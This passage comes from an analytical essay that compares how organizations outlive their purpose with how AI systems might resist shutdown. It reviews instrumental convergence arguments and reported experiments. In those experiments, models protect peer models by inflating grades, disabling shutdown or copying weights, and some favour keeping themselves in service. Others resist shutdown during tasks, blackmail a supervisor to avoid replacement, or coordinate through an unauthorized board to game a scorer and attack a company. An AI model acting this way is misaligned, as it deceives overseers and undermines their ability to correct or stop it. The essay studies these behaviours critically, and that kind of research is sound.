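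Dated records can separate copying from selection. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker traced the spread of civil service reform, which replaced patronage with appointment by examination, among American cities between 1880 and 1935. Where states did not require the reform, a city's own characteristics, such as the make-up of its population, helped predict whether it adopted the reform in the early years but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that cities were by then adopting it because people had come to expect it of a well-run city. Copying explains this pattern, but selection hardly can, because cities rarely close.

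There is also some evidence of inheritance. Damon Phillips studied fifty years of Silicon Valley law firms, many of them started by lawyers who had left older firms. He argued that these founders took resources and routines with them, and that these affected the new firms' chances of survival. This is closer to biological descent than imitation is, because a new firm had identifiable parents.

Neither study concerns a habit of outliving one's purpose, and I know of none that traces such a habit from one organization to another. Whether survival is intended also depends on why people copy the habit. If the head of a charity sets up a reserve because she has seen that charities with reserves last longer, she intends hers to last. Its survival is unintended only if she copies the rule for some other reason, for example because a funder expects it or because every charity she knows has one. The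 later cities in Tolbert and Zucker's study suggest that people often do copy for such reasons.

Copying other organizations favors survival, because people can consult only organizations that still exist. When Melvin Glasser thought about the polio foundation's future, he had in mind hundreds of American organizations that had changed their function. A charity that had closed would have had no office for him to write to. Anyone who looks for precedents after completing a mission will find far more organizations that took up new goals than organizations that closed, and may assume that taking up a new goal is normal.

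### What kind of survival the cases show

The polio foundation and NATO are cases of planned survival, so neither supports the idea that survival-seeking can arise without anyone's intention.

The best evidence is for by-product survival, in which an organization lasts because its members pursue other aims. Examples include the YMCA secretaries who filled their classes, the women who stayed in the temperance union for companionship, and the card players in the Townsend clubs. Messinger thought the Townsend leaders were also trying to preserve the organizational structure, which would make their part intentional. Michels's account of the German party also fits if we read it as a claim about officials protecting their livelihoods, not as an explanation of the August 1914 vote.

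If leaders cling to office because of what they would lose, those with little to lose should let go more easily. They did in the printers' union, which paid its officers modest salaries, and in Hudson's association, where nobody gained much by building up a department. Both organizations were unusual in other ways, so the comparison is not decisive, but it supports the by-product explanation.

So survival-seeking can arise when no member intends it, in the limited sense that each of them may be after something else. Their intentions still matter, because in most of these cases the conduct that kept the organization going would stop without the salaries, companionship and fees.

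The claim that organizations have a drive to survive, separate from their members' aims and from sorting, is weak. The needs Selznick attributes to organizations either reduce to what particular officials wanted and feared, or explain nothing. The claim that organizations can survive without anyone aiming at it is stronger, but the evidence for it is uneven. Some sorting is bound to happen wherever closure rates differ, because the kinds of organization that close less often come to make up more of those that remain. Kaufman's long-lived bureaus are probably an example. But the bureaus' officials, clients and allies in Congress also had aims, and a count of survivors cannot separate the effect of those aims from the effect of sorting.

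The YMCA may be the best place to look for selection with copying, because its many local branches were independent enough to differ and could see what the others were doing. If the branches that kept to Bible classes closed while those with gymnasiums grew and became models for new ones, then selection explains part of the change that Zald and Denton attributed to customers and secretaries. If existing branches instead replaced their classes with gymnasiums, the secretaries made the change themselves.

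## Which of these processes could operate in an AI system

In most of the cases so far, an organization lasted because people in or around it wanted something, such as a salary, companionship at meetings or the repayment of a debt. An AI system has no officials to pay. It also has no ancestors that survived by avoiding death, and some researchers conclude that it would have no reason to protect itself.

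Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not supply its own goals. They defined it as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. In animals, they argued, intelligence and the goal of survival are linked because intelligence evolved by helping them survive, and even the simplest animals have survival instincts. AI systems have no such history, so in their view these systems can serve whatever goals people give them. They added that intelligence and dominance often occur separately among animals too. Female Asian elephants, for example, live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies.

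Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, had already argued that a machine could protect itself without any such instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he described tendencies that he expected in every sufficiently advanced AI system "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, is a robot that plays chess. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so one that chooses the actions that lead to the most chess will try to stop people switching it off.

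The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that certain means improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals (goals it pursues for their own sake), so many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Survival is one of them for any agent whose goal extends into the future, because the agent can usually do more to achieve the goal if it still exists.

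LeCun and Zador do not answer this argument, because they deny that machines would value survival for itself, and Bostrom agrees that machines need not. He begins his paper by warning readers against expecting human passions in machines, and he thinks that Omohundro's word "drive" invites the same mistake. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would normally call this a drive.

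Evidence from organizations cannot settle this dispute, because evolved creatures run all of them. But the German socialists who protected their party as a means to socialism reasoned as Bostrom expects agents to, and a member with no salary to lose had the same reason to protect the party as any official.

### Corporations and governments as a test

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace tested the wider argument that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe by restating it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals that society wants. A firm whose only aim is revenue might do well for years before it had enough influence to cause blatant harm. Corporations can also do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, they should eventually take control of the future.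 Grace accepted that corporations cause real problems, but few people think these threaten humanity's existence, so she concluded that the argument proves too much.

Grace expected the reply that the people in corporations restrain them, or that corporations are not clever or coherent enough. She wrote that, if so, the argument about AI has to mention these limits and explain why they would not apply to AI. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) tried to do so in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They argued that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity because it employs relatively few people, who only partly share its aims and find it hard to coordinate. They expect developers to keep building more capable AI systems until some can overpower us.

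*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a short reply to Grace on an online forum, argues that she chose the wrong organizations. The most powerful governments are much larger than any corporation, and they have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. The reply leaves open whether this record supports or undermines the case for AI risk.

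Both comparisons concern how much harm a powerful organization does, which is separate from whether it seeks to survive. Government bureaus defend themselves vigorously and often successfully, but mostly by lobbying committees and finding allies. An AI system could likewise act to stay in operation without threatening anyone's life. Comparing AI systems with organizations is most useful for identifying what limits such conduct. An organization can act only through people who might refuse, resign or tell a newspaper, but an AI system that can do the work itself doesn't depend on their consent.

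### Why an agent might not stop when its task is done

An agent that protects itself only as a means to its goal may lose its reason to do so once it achieves the goal. This depends on how sure it is that it has succeeded and what it would have to give up to carry on.

Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it has completed its only task. It values success at 100 and failure at 0, so stopping now has an expected value of 99. If it carries on, it will repair half of any failures, which raises the chance of success to 99.5 per cent and the expected value to 99.5. The agent will therefore stop only if carrying on has a penalty greater than 0.5.

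Each further round of checking is worth less. If each round repairs half of the failures that remain, the second is worth 0.25 and the third 0.125. The agent can gain no more than 1 in total, because removing all of its original doubt is worth only 1. If each round uses resources worth 0.1, the agent will do three rounds and stop, since a fourth would add only about 0.06. If each round uses resources worth 0.001, it will do nine. If the rounds use nothing the agent values, it will never stop.

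Bostrom described an agent in this last position, whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses some extra resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, and then it checks again. The benefit of each check soon becomes tiny, but the agent will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

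A cost affects an agent's choice only if the agent takes it into account. If a company pays for the electricity and the agent's objective does not include the bill, the bill gives the agent no reason to avoid another round. Something similar can happen in an organization when the people who decide to continue are spending other people's money, although donors can stop giving, as the polio foundation's did.

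A time limit can remove the reason to continue. If the agent gets credit only for paperclips that exist at noon, nothing it does after noon can improve the result. But the limit has to be definite. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose *Instrumental Divergence* criticizes Bostrom's thesis, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no use for extra resources or greater intelligence, because acquiring them would delay the milk. Once it has delivered the milk, though, it may still doubt whether it went to the right house, and since late milk is presumably better than none, checking becomes worthwhile. An instruction to deliver the milk within ten minutes would avoid this.

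Developers could also limit the agent's effort, for example to ten rounds of checking. This works if the limit is part of the task, so that an eleventh round counts as doing the job badly. If the limit is only imposed from outside, Omohundro would expect a sufficiently capable system to try to get around it.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers asking the agent for only a certain probability of success, such as 99 per cent. The agent could never be fully certain that it had reached 99 per cent, so it might start checking that instead. It would do this only if it tried to maximize its chance of having met the target. An agent with a rule to stop as soon as its own estimate passes 99 per cent would stop, even if the estimate was wrong.

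An agent with other work to do would also stop checking sooner, because it would start the next job once that was worth more than another recount. But a queue of jobs gives it a continuing reason to stay in operation. In this respect, a general-purpose assistant is more like a town's fire brigade than the polio foundation.

In the example, the agent's reason to resist being switched off is strongest before it starts the task. If nobody else would do the task, the agent loses about 99 by being switched off before it starts, but only 0.5 by being switched off after it finishes. A penalty of 1 for resisting would therefore deter it at the end but make almost no difference at the beginning. In an organization, success can instead give the staff more reason to resist closure, because they may lose their livelihoods when the work is finished.

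### Objections to instrumental convergence

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that some things are useful for many goals but denies that this tells us much about what agents will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predicting catastrophe requires a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he thinks nobody has established it.

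The agent with 32 paperclips has only one goal, so nothing else restrains it. An agent that also gave weight to its users' instructions might stop after one check if they had asked it to. The finished-task example therefore shows how an agent behaves when it has a single goal and no penalty for effort, but leaves open whether developers will build such agents.

Thorstad also discusses a 2021 attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues to prove that most goals favour staying in operation. They modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and represented shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 3 and the states in two nearby rooms have rewards of 0, 1 or 2, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the 3 with the reward of a state in one of the rooms, the agent goes to that state instead. The rooms contain several states and shutdown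 is only one, so most ways of rearranging the rewards lead the agent away from shutdown.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearranged ones. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and the many other crimes he could commit against her do not make his helping a matter of luck. He also shows that counting arrangements of rewards can give the opposite result. If designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave, then most arrangements favour entering it. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same, but in that case the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

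I think this objection rules out using the theorem as a forecast. It does not affect the paperclip example, which doesn't depend on counting possible goals. Thorstad's confidence that sensible training would produce sensible values needs its own evidence, particularly for systems whose developers gave little thought to shutdown during training.

Gallow started from Bostrom's idea that an intelligent agent might have almost any goal, and asked what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He did not find that such an agent would be more likely than not to promote its own survival or acquire resources. Critics replied that his models did not represent acquiring resources now to use later, which is the behaviour Bostrom had in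 mind. Gallow answered that he had used standard decision theory, and that anyone who objected to how he assigned probabilities to desires should propose a better method. That is fair, because a claim about what most agents would do means little until someone specifies which agents are likely to exist.

Researchers also disagree about whether an agent would protect its goals. Bostrom thought protecting them would, in a sense, matter more to software agents than survival. An agent that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

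If Bostrom is right, such an agent would keep its goal and could give up any one copy of itself, whereas the leaders of the March of Dimes kept the organization and replaced its goal. Goal succession like the charity's would then be unlikely in an AI system unless its developers caused it, as they do whenever they give an existing system a new job.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that these arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the conclusion that such an agent would be dangerous. On the simplest account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. The agent then always has a reason to recheck its paperclips, because each check makes success at least slightly more likely. But people do not usually think they have a real reason to count 32 paperclips for the thousandth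 time.

Grace makes a more practical objection. Taking over the universe might help her find romance, she writes, but it would be too expensive and difficult to be worth considering. The same may be true of most goals people give AI systems. She imagines systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. These systems sell people far too much, but murder is never their best strategy. Jenner and Treutlein answer that people will ask AI systems to do things humanity has so far failed to do, and that doing them will often involve acquiring resources or manipulating people.

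Taking over the world is very hard, but a software agent might stay in operation simply by failing to report that it has finished. We should therefore expect mild survival-seeking more than the dramatic kind, from agents that plan ahead, have unfinished work and can continue with little effort.

### Training that leaves the wrong goal behind

An AI system could also protect itself without working out that survival is useful. Developers often train a system by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The officials Merton described learned to respect rules in a similar way, because their employers rewarded it, and some came to treat following the rules as an end in itself.

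The closest parallel in AI is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. Thorstad describes two cases that researchers reported in 2022. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. In the other, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and in new environments it destroyed the forest. Collecting keys and chopping quickly were useful during training, and the agents continued these behaviors when they no longer served the intended goal.

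This differs from giving a system the wrong score. Thorstad mentions an agent that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. That agent did what its score rewarded, as Ridgway's employment interviewers did. In the keys example, the problem was what the agent learned, and it appeared only when its surroundings changed.

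Survival could become a goal in the same way. Suppose developers train a system on a long computer game in which it earns points for as long as it keeps playing, so it learns to avoid whatever ends the game. If they later use it to control a warehouse, it might avoid the command that ends a shift, although it has never reasoned about its own future. This example is invented, but it shows a gap in the argument about evolution. A training method, like natural selection, can favour staying in operation, even if nobody planned it.

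Organizations acquired a concern for survival from the people they employed. Language models might acquire self-preserving behavior by imitation, because they learn by predicting human writing, much of which is by and about people who fear death. Bostrom thought that a machine copied directly from a human brain might inherit human motives, and a model trained on text could perhaps inherit some of the behavior that goes with them.

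Thorstad thinks that goal misgeneralization will become less of a problem as systems learn from a wider range of situations. The clearest examples come from very simple agents. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, its response explained why this would be a mistake.

This shows that the model can identify the purpose of the game, but not that it would always act on that purpose. Many of Merton's officials could surely have explained what their rules were for. Jenner and Treutlein made a similar point in 2022, writing that an AI system might well know it was not doing what people wanted, but that this knowledge would not matter unless developers could direct the system towards what people wanted.

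Goal displacement may in one respect be harder to correct in an AI system than in an office. A clerk who keeps filling in a useless form out of caution will stop if her employer promises not to penalize her for skipping it. Once training ends, changing the rewards has no effect on a system that simply acts as it learned to, so its developers have to retrain or replace it.

### Selection and loyal users

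Selection can also favour survival among AI systems, whatever goals they have learned. Developers produce many versions, keep some and discard the rest. They often build the next generation from those they keep, so traits can be passed on and become stronger. The American AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels think that "evolvable AI", meaning AI that could itself evolve, might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence.

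The traits that selection favours depend on who is selecting. At present, developers select AI systems much as breeders select animals, and few would knowingly keep a version that resisted replacement. LeCun and Zador's conclusion may therefore hold for systems that developers choose carefully, though it would hold because of selection rather than its absence. The conclusion is less secure if AI systems begin to copy themselves, or if developers select for a trait that happens to make a system hard to remove.

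Users' attachment is one such trait. If a company retires popular versions of a chatbot more slowly because people complain, those versions will make up a growing share of the ones that remain, even if no chatbot tries to survive. The share of organizations with a reserve rule grew in the same way.

Some users resisted the retirement of GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026. Like the workers who bought the Rath Packing Company, they defended something they depended on when its owner was willing to give it up. The model did not have to do anything. Businesses that have built products around a particular model could have a financial reason to resist its retirement. A developer that promises to keep an old model available also makes a commitment in Selznick's sense, because it must reserve money and computers that it might have used for something else.

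Users' efforts to keep a model in service would explain why it stays there, but they would not be evidence that the model seeks to survive. It could become harder to tell whether the model itself was seeking to survive if training rewarded it for keeping people in conversation. Behaviour that its developers had rewarded as good service might then also win the model defenders, as the TVA's farm programme did for that agency.

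### What an AI system can do that an organization cannot

Michels's explanation transfers least well to AI systems because it depends on officials protecting their livelihoods, and a model has no livelihood or social standing to lose. But the people who earn their living from a model, including its developers, may keep a poor system going for the same reasons that party officials stayed in their posts.

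Developers can also store a copy of a model and start it again years later exactly as it was, so switching it off need not destroy it. Closing an organization is hard to reverse because it soon loses its staff, habits and supporters. An AI agent may therefore have less reason to resist being switched off, provided that it expects someone to start it again and that its goal can still be achieved later.

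Developers can alter a model directly by retraining it, whereas trustees who want to change a charity's purpose must persuade its staff and donors or wait for them to leave. Bostrom argues that an agent with long-term goals would have a reason to prevent such changes. If so, retraining may be easiest with the systems that need it least. Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, while historians have no such access to Basil O'Connor's mind. Thorstad notes, however, that even current systems remain difficult to interpret, and that a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

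Whether a model keeps goals from one task to the next makes a large difference. A model with no record of earlier conversations has no continuing project to protect. It may still avoid stopping within a task, but its reason for doing so ends with the conversation. An agent that keeps notes and works on a project for months has something to preserve. If it can write its own instructions for the next session, a mistaken goal could persist in the notes even after developers retrain the model.

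### Groups of AI agents

When many agents work together, the group may resemble an organization more closely than any single model does. Suppose a company sets up 50 agents to investigate a software fault. One assigns the work, another restarts any agent that stops responding, and a third asks for a progress report every hour. They find and repair the fault on the second day. The third agent still asks for reports, the others still write them, and the first treats each unanswered question in a report as new work. This can happen even if no agent was given, or has learned, the goal of keeping the group going.

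This is the same by-product survival found in human organizations, but with fewer things to end it. Volunteers get bored and staff find better jobs, but agents do not leave for such reasons, so the group can continue until someone cuts off its budget. The group may also lack the dissent that limits human organizations. If all 50 agents are copies of the same model, they may make the same mistake about whether the work is finished, whereas at least one of 50 employees would probably ask why the group was still running.

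A designer can guard against this more easily than the founder of a charity can. She can assign one agent, preferably based on a different model, to decide whether the original task is complete, and give it the authority to shut the others down. She can also set a date on which the whole group stops unless a person renews it. Hudson's association also made letting go routine, but it relied on its members to keep doing it. Software can enforce an expiry date automatically, as long as no agent has permission to change it.

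## What tests show about self-preservation in current AI systems

Since 2025, several research teams have tested AI agents in simulated settings where the agents could interfere with their own shutdown. In many of these tests, the agents did so without being told to.

An AI agent might resist shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, as in Omohundro's example of the chess-playing robot. Training might instead have made staying in operation a goal in itself. Or the agent might be imitating its training text, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be turned off.

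Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing the test. An agent that protects itself only to finish a task should accept shutdown once the task is done or another system with the same instructions has taken over, while an agent that has survival as a goal should still resist. An agent that is imitating stories should behave differently when researchers present the same choice as routine office administration. Most studies include only one or two of these variations, so their results usually fit more than one explanation.

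### Models that protect other models

In spring 2026 Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that models also protect one another. They tested eight models from American and Chinese companies. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. At a fictional company, one model had to grade another model's work or look after the server that held the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it did the job properly, the company would shut the other model down. It had no instructions to prevent this.

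Each of the eight models protected the other model in some trials. They raised its marks, changed the settings that controlled its shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two models had a good working history. Models also protected uncooperative models, though less often. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the task, and its replies described the shutdown as unethical.

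Neither task completion nor self-preservation explains the dishonest grading, because a model could have completed its task by grading honestly and its own survival was not at stake. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers thought that the models might be reproducing patterns from human writing, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Other researchers later replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose his job if the model marked him down. The four models they compared protected the human about as much as the AI, and in both cases the manager had asked for honest marks and did not get them. This makes loyalty among AI systems an unlikely explanation. The models seem to have given software the consideration that they would give a person.

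The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates. The same researchers repeated the original experiments on five of the models and found the same pattern, but their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it reran that model.

Song's team also tested self-protection. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone, but in 31 per cent when it knew of a peer. A stable goal of surviving should not depend so heavily on whether the model knows of a peer. In one case Gemini 3 Flash wrote in its reasoning that its peer would "lose its partner", which sounds more like fiction than a plan for finishing a task. Researchers could test whether the models are imitating human relationships by replacing the peer with something that nobody writes stories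 about, such as a backup program with an equally good record. If the program had the same effect, imitation would be a poor explanation.

### Judging one's own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model considered 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Both versions of a scenario gave the same test scores, with the replacement's average up to 5 percentage points higher.

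Migliarini and colleagues defined the self-preservation rate as the share of scenarios in which a model advised keeping the old system when it was the old system, and switching when it was the new one. A model that considered only the scores would give the same advice in both roles, so its rate would be zero. A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25 per cent, but it would favour the other system in both roles just as often, and the researchers found that pattern extremely rare.

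Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40 per cent. A version of xAI's Grok 4 had the highest, at 77.7 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 61.3 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5 per cent. Models in the role of the old system often cited switching costs and operational risks that the scenario did not mention, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when in the role of the new one.

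As a control, the researchers also asked each model to judge the two systems as an outsider. In that role, the models tended to keep the old system when the improvement was tiny and to switch when it was larger. Models playing the new system mostly made the same choices, but those playing the old system often did not, so most of the bias came from the role that faced replacement.

The test involved no real shutdown and gave the model no task to protect. A model in the role of the old system may have just been arguing for the side it was assigned. The outsider control cannot rule this out, because an outsider has no side to argue. A better control would tell the model that it works for the firm that sells the old system and will stay in service whatever the company decides. Any bias that remained would be advocacy rather than self-preservation.

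The effect of extra reasoning is also evidence against calculated self-protection. The rate for OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 70 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting to 38 per cent on its highest. If the models were working out that survival is useful, we would expect more reasoning to strengthen the bias. But the extra reasoning may also have helped the models notice they were being tested. The reasoning version of one Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 20 per cent when it was told it was being evaluated.

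A direct instruction to accept replacement lowered the rate to 3 per cent in the reasoning version and from 77 to 32 per cent in the version without extended reasoning.

A low rate of self-preservation does not always show good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues used the published scores of real models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with worse scores. It may have been deferring to whoever proposed a change. Trustees who agreed to close their charity whenever anyone suggested it would also show no attachment to its survival, but they would be poor judges of whether its work was done.

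### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI and reported them in 2025 and again in 2026. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the later version. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, a notice warned each model that its next request for a problem would run a program to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

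Thorstad did not find these rates surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He was more struck by the results when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

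Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that the instructions were ambiguous, because the same user had told the models to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. In their own version of the test, they counted a model as complying only if it went straight on to the request that would shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 7 per cent of runs at first, and in 84 per cent when told in advance to allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came before everything else and explained how to comply, it did so in all 1,000 runs.

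Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told Gemini that its machine would be wiped and that a newer model would replace it, which should have provoked a survival instinct if it had one. It still complied every time. With these clearer instructions, o3 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda read Gemini's written reasoning from runs in which it had not complied, they found that it often included speculation that the notice was part of the puzzle.

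In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant repeated part of Palisade's work on shutdown resistance. o4-mini resisted in about 15 per cent of 100 runs under Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs under instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's. The true rate under the second set could still be as high as about 3 per cent, which could matter in a system that people use millions of times a day.

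Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, including when the pair tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test. A Palisade researcher replied that both teams agreed the models resisted largely to complete their task, and that Palisade had never claimed they had a drive to survive. The researcher added that even the strongest wording had not eliminated resistance in every model. The researcher also said that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, whereas Palisade had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

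Neither side takes the experiment as evidence that models value survival for its own sake. But Omohundro predicted that agents would avoid shutdown in order to finish their tasks, so explaining the behavior this way is only partly reassuring. The two sides still disagree about how easily instructions can override this behavior, and whether developers can foresee every situation that needs an instruction. A model that obeys a clear instruction to allow shutdown may also still have a weak preference for survival that obedience outweighs.

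Thorstad thinks such results only weakly support predictions of catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, one study of one task is a narrow basis for general conclusions, and persistent resistance was mostly limited to Grok 4.

### Blackmail and scarcity

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which described a test that gave its Claude 4 model access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock that day. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic found at least some willingness to do such harm in models from every major provider it tested, according to the part of its account reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

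Anthropic also ran a version in which the model had no explicit goal, and a new model with the same priorities was about to replace it. Most models still resorted to blackmail, though an agent concerned only with its work would have had little reason to, since the new model would continue that work. Some of the models' reasoning included doubts that the replacement really had the same priorities, which would restore the motive of protecting the work that Anthropic had tried to remove. Other outputs contained claims that self-preservation was critical, or invented ethical rules that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a combination of causes.

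Google DeepMind researchers reached a different conclusion in March 2026. According to Kahn, they found that earlier results showing blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. The risk fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's version of the test that gave no goal, unless the models or some other feature of the prompts explain the difference. Running both teams' prompts on the same models would show which explanation is right.

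Neither result rules out the possibility that the models were imitating fiction, because Anthropic's scenario resembles a thriller. A more ordinary version could hide the same two facts among hundreds of routine emails and describe the shutdown as the end of a software licence. If the blackmail largely disappeared, the models had probably been imitating fiction, but if it continued, a stable goal would become more plausible.

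*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested agents that had no assigned task. The agents, based on eight models now well behind the leading ones, lived on a simulated grid where moving and waiting used up energy. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or attack others to take theirs, and an agent that ran out was removed. When two agents had little energy and no way to gather more, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy equally often.

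Adding one sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game reduced its attacks to 17 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami thought this suggested that the original aggression might reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it faded when the model treated the situation as a game. But a genuine instinct should not be so easy to remove by changing the description, and the result fits imitation at least as well. Their instructions also told agents that they would "die" without energy and could "kill" others to get it, which already framed the situation as a struggle for life. Replacing "kill" with milder words in preliminary trials made little difference, but the agents could still die.

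In a further test, the researchers told agents to collect treasure beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o and three other models crossed it in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. This test comes closer to separating survival as a goal from survival as a means, because an agent that cared only about the treasure would accept death to reach it. But the instructions said that an agent entering the zone would die soon, so some agents may have expected to die before they reached the treasure. The reported percentages for attacks and crossings are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests as few as six trials for each. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the agents' behavior to the survival reasoning found throughout human writing.

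### What groups of agents do

Two studies offer evidence on whether a group of agents can behave in ways that its members would not. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams of the same model on twelve business tasks. In ten of them, a consultancy wrote proposals for clients. One client was a regional bank that wanted to raise its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks involved writing software. The researchers scored each result for business value and for how well it followed the model developer's published principles of conduct.

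On the consultancy tasks, teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than a single model on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Single models refused more tasks, but this explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. Team size and structure made little difference.

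The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, left out considerations that weren't in their instructions. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but the others ignored these concerns and then left them out of later messages. On one software task, an agent approved another agent's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible, although it had devised a more balanced method itself. Dissent within a group of copies can therefore be lost, much as TVA's departments lost their argument over reservoir land without changing their minds.

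Better training of the individual model helped on some tasks. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to less than 0.05 on the consultancy tasks but stayed the same on a news recommendation task. The researchers found no consistent gap in the two OpenAI models they tried. They measured ethics and business results, not whether teams prolong their own existence, but they did show that a group's operative goal can differ from the one its members would pursue alone.

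In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had set them up as a group, but they coordinated the attack over several days through a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days in total at OpenAI.

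*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation used the board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get its automatic scorer to accept the cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 took part in the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked.

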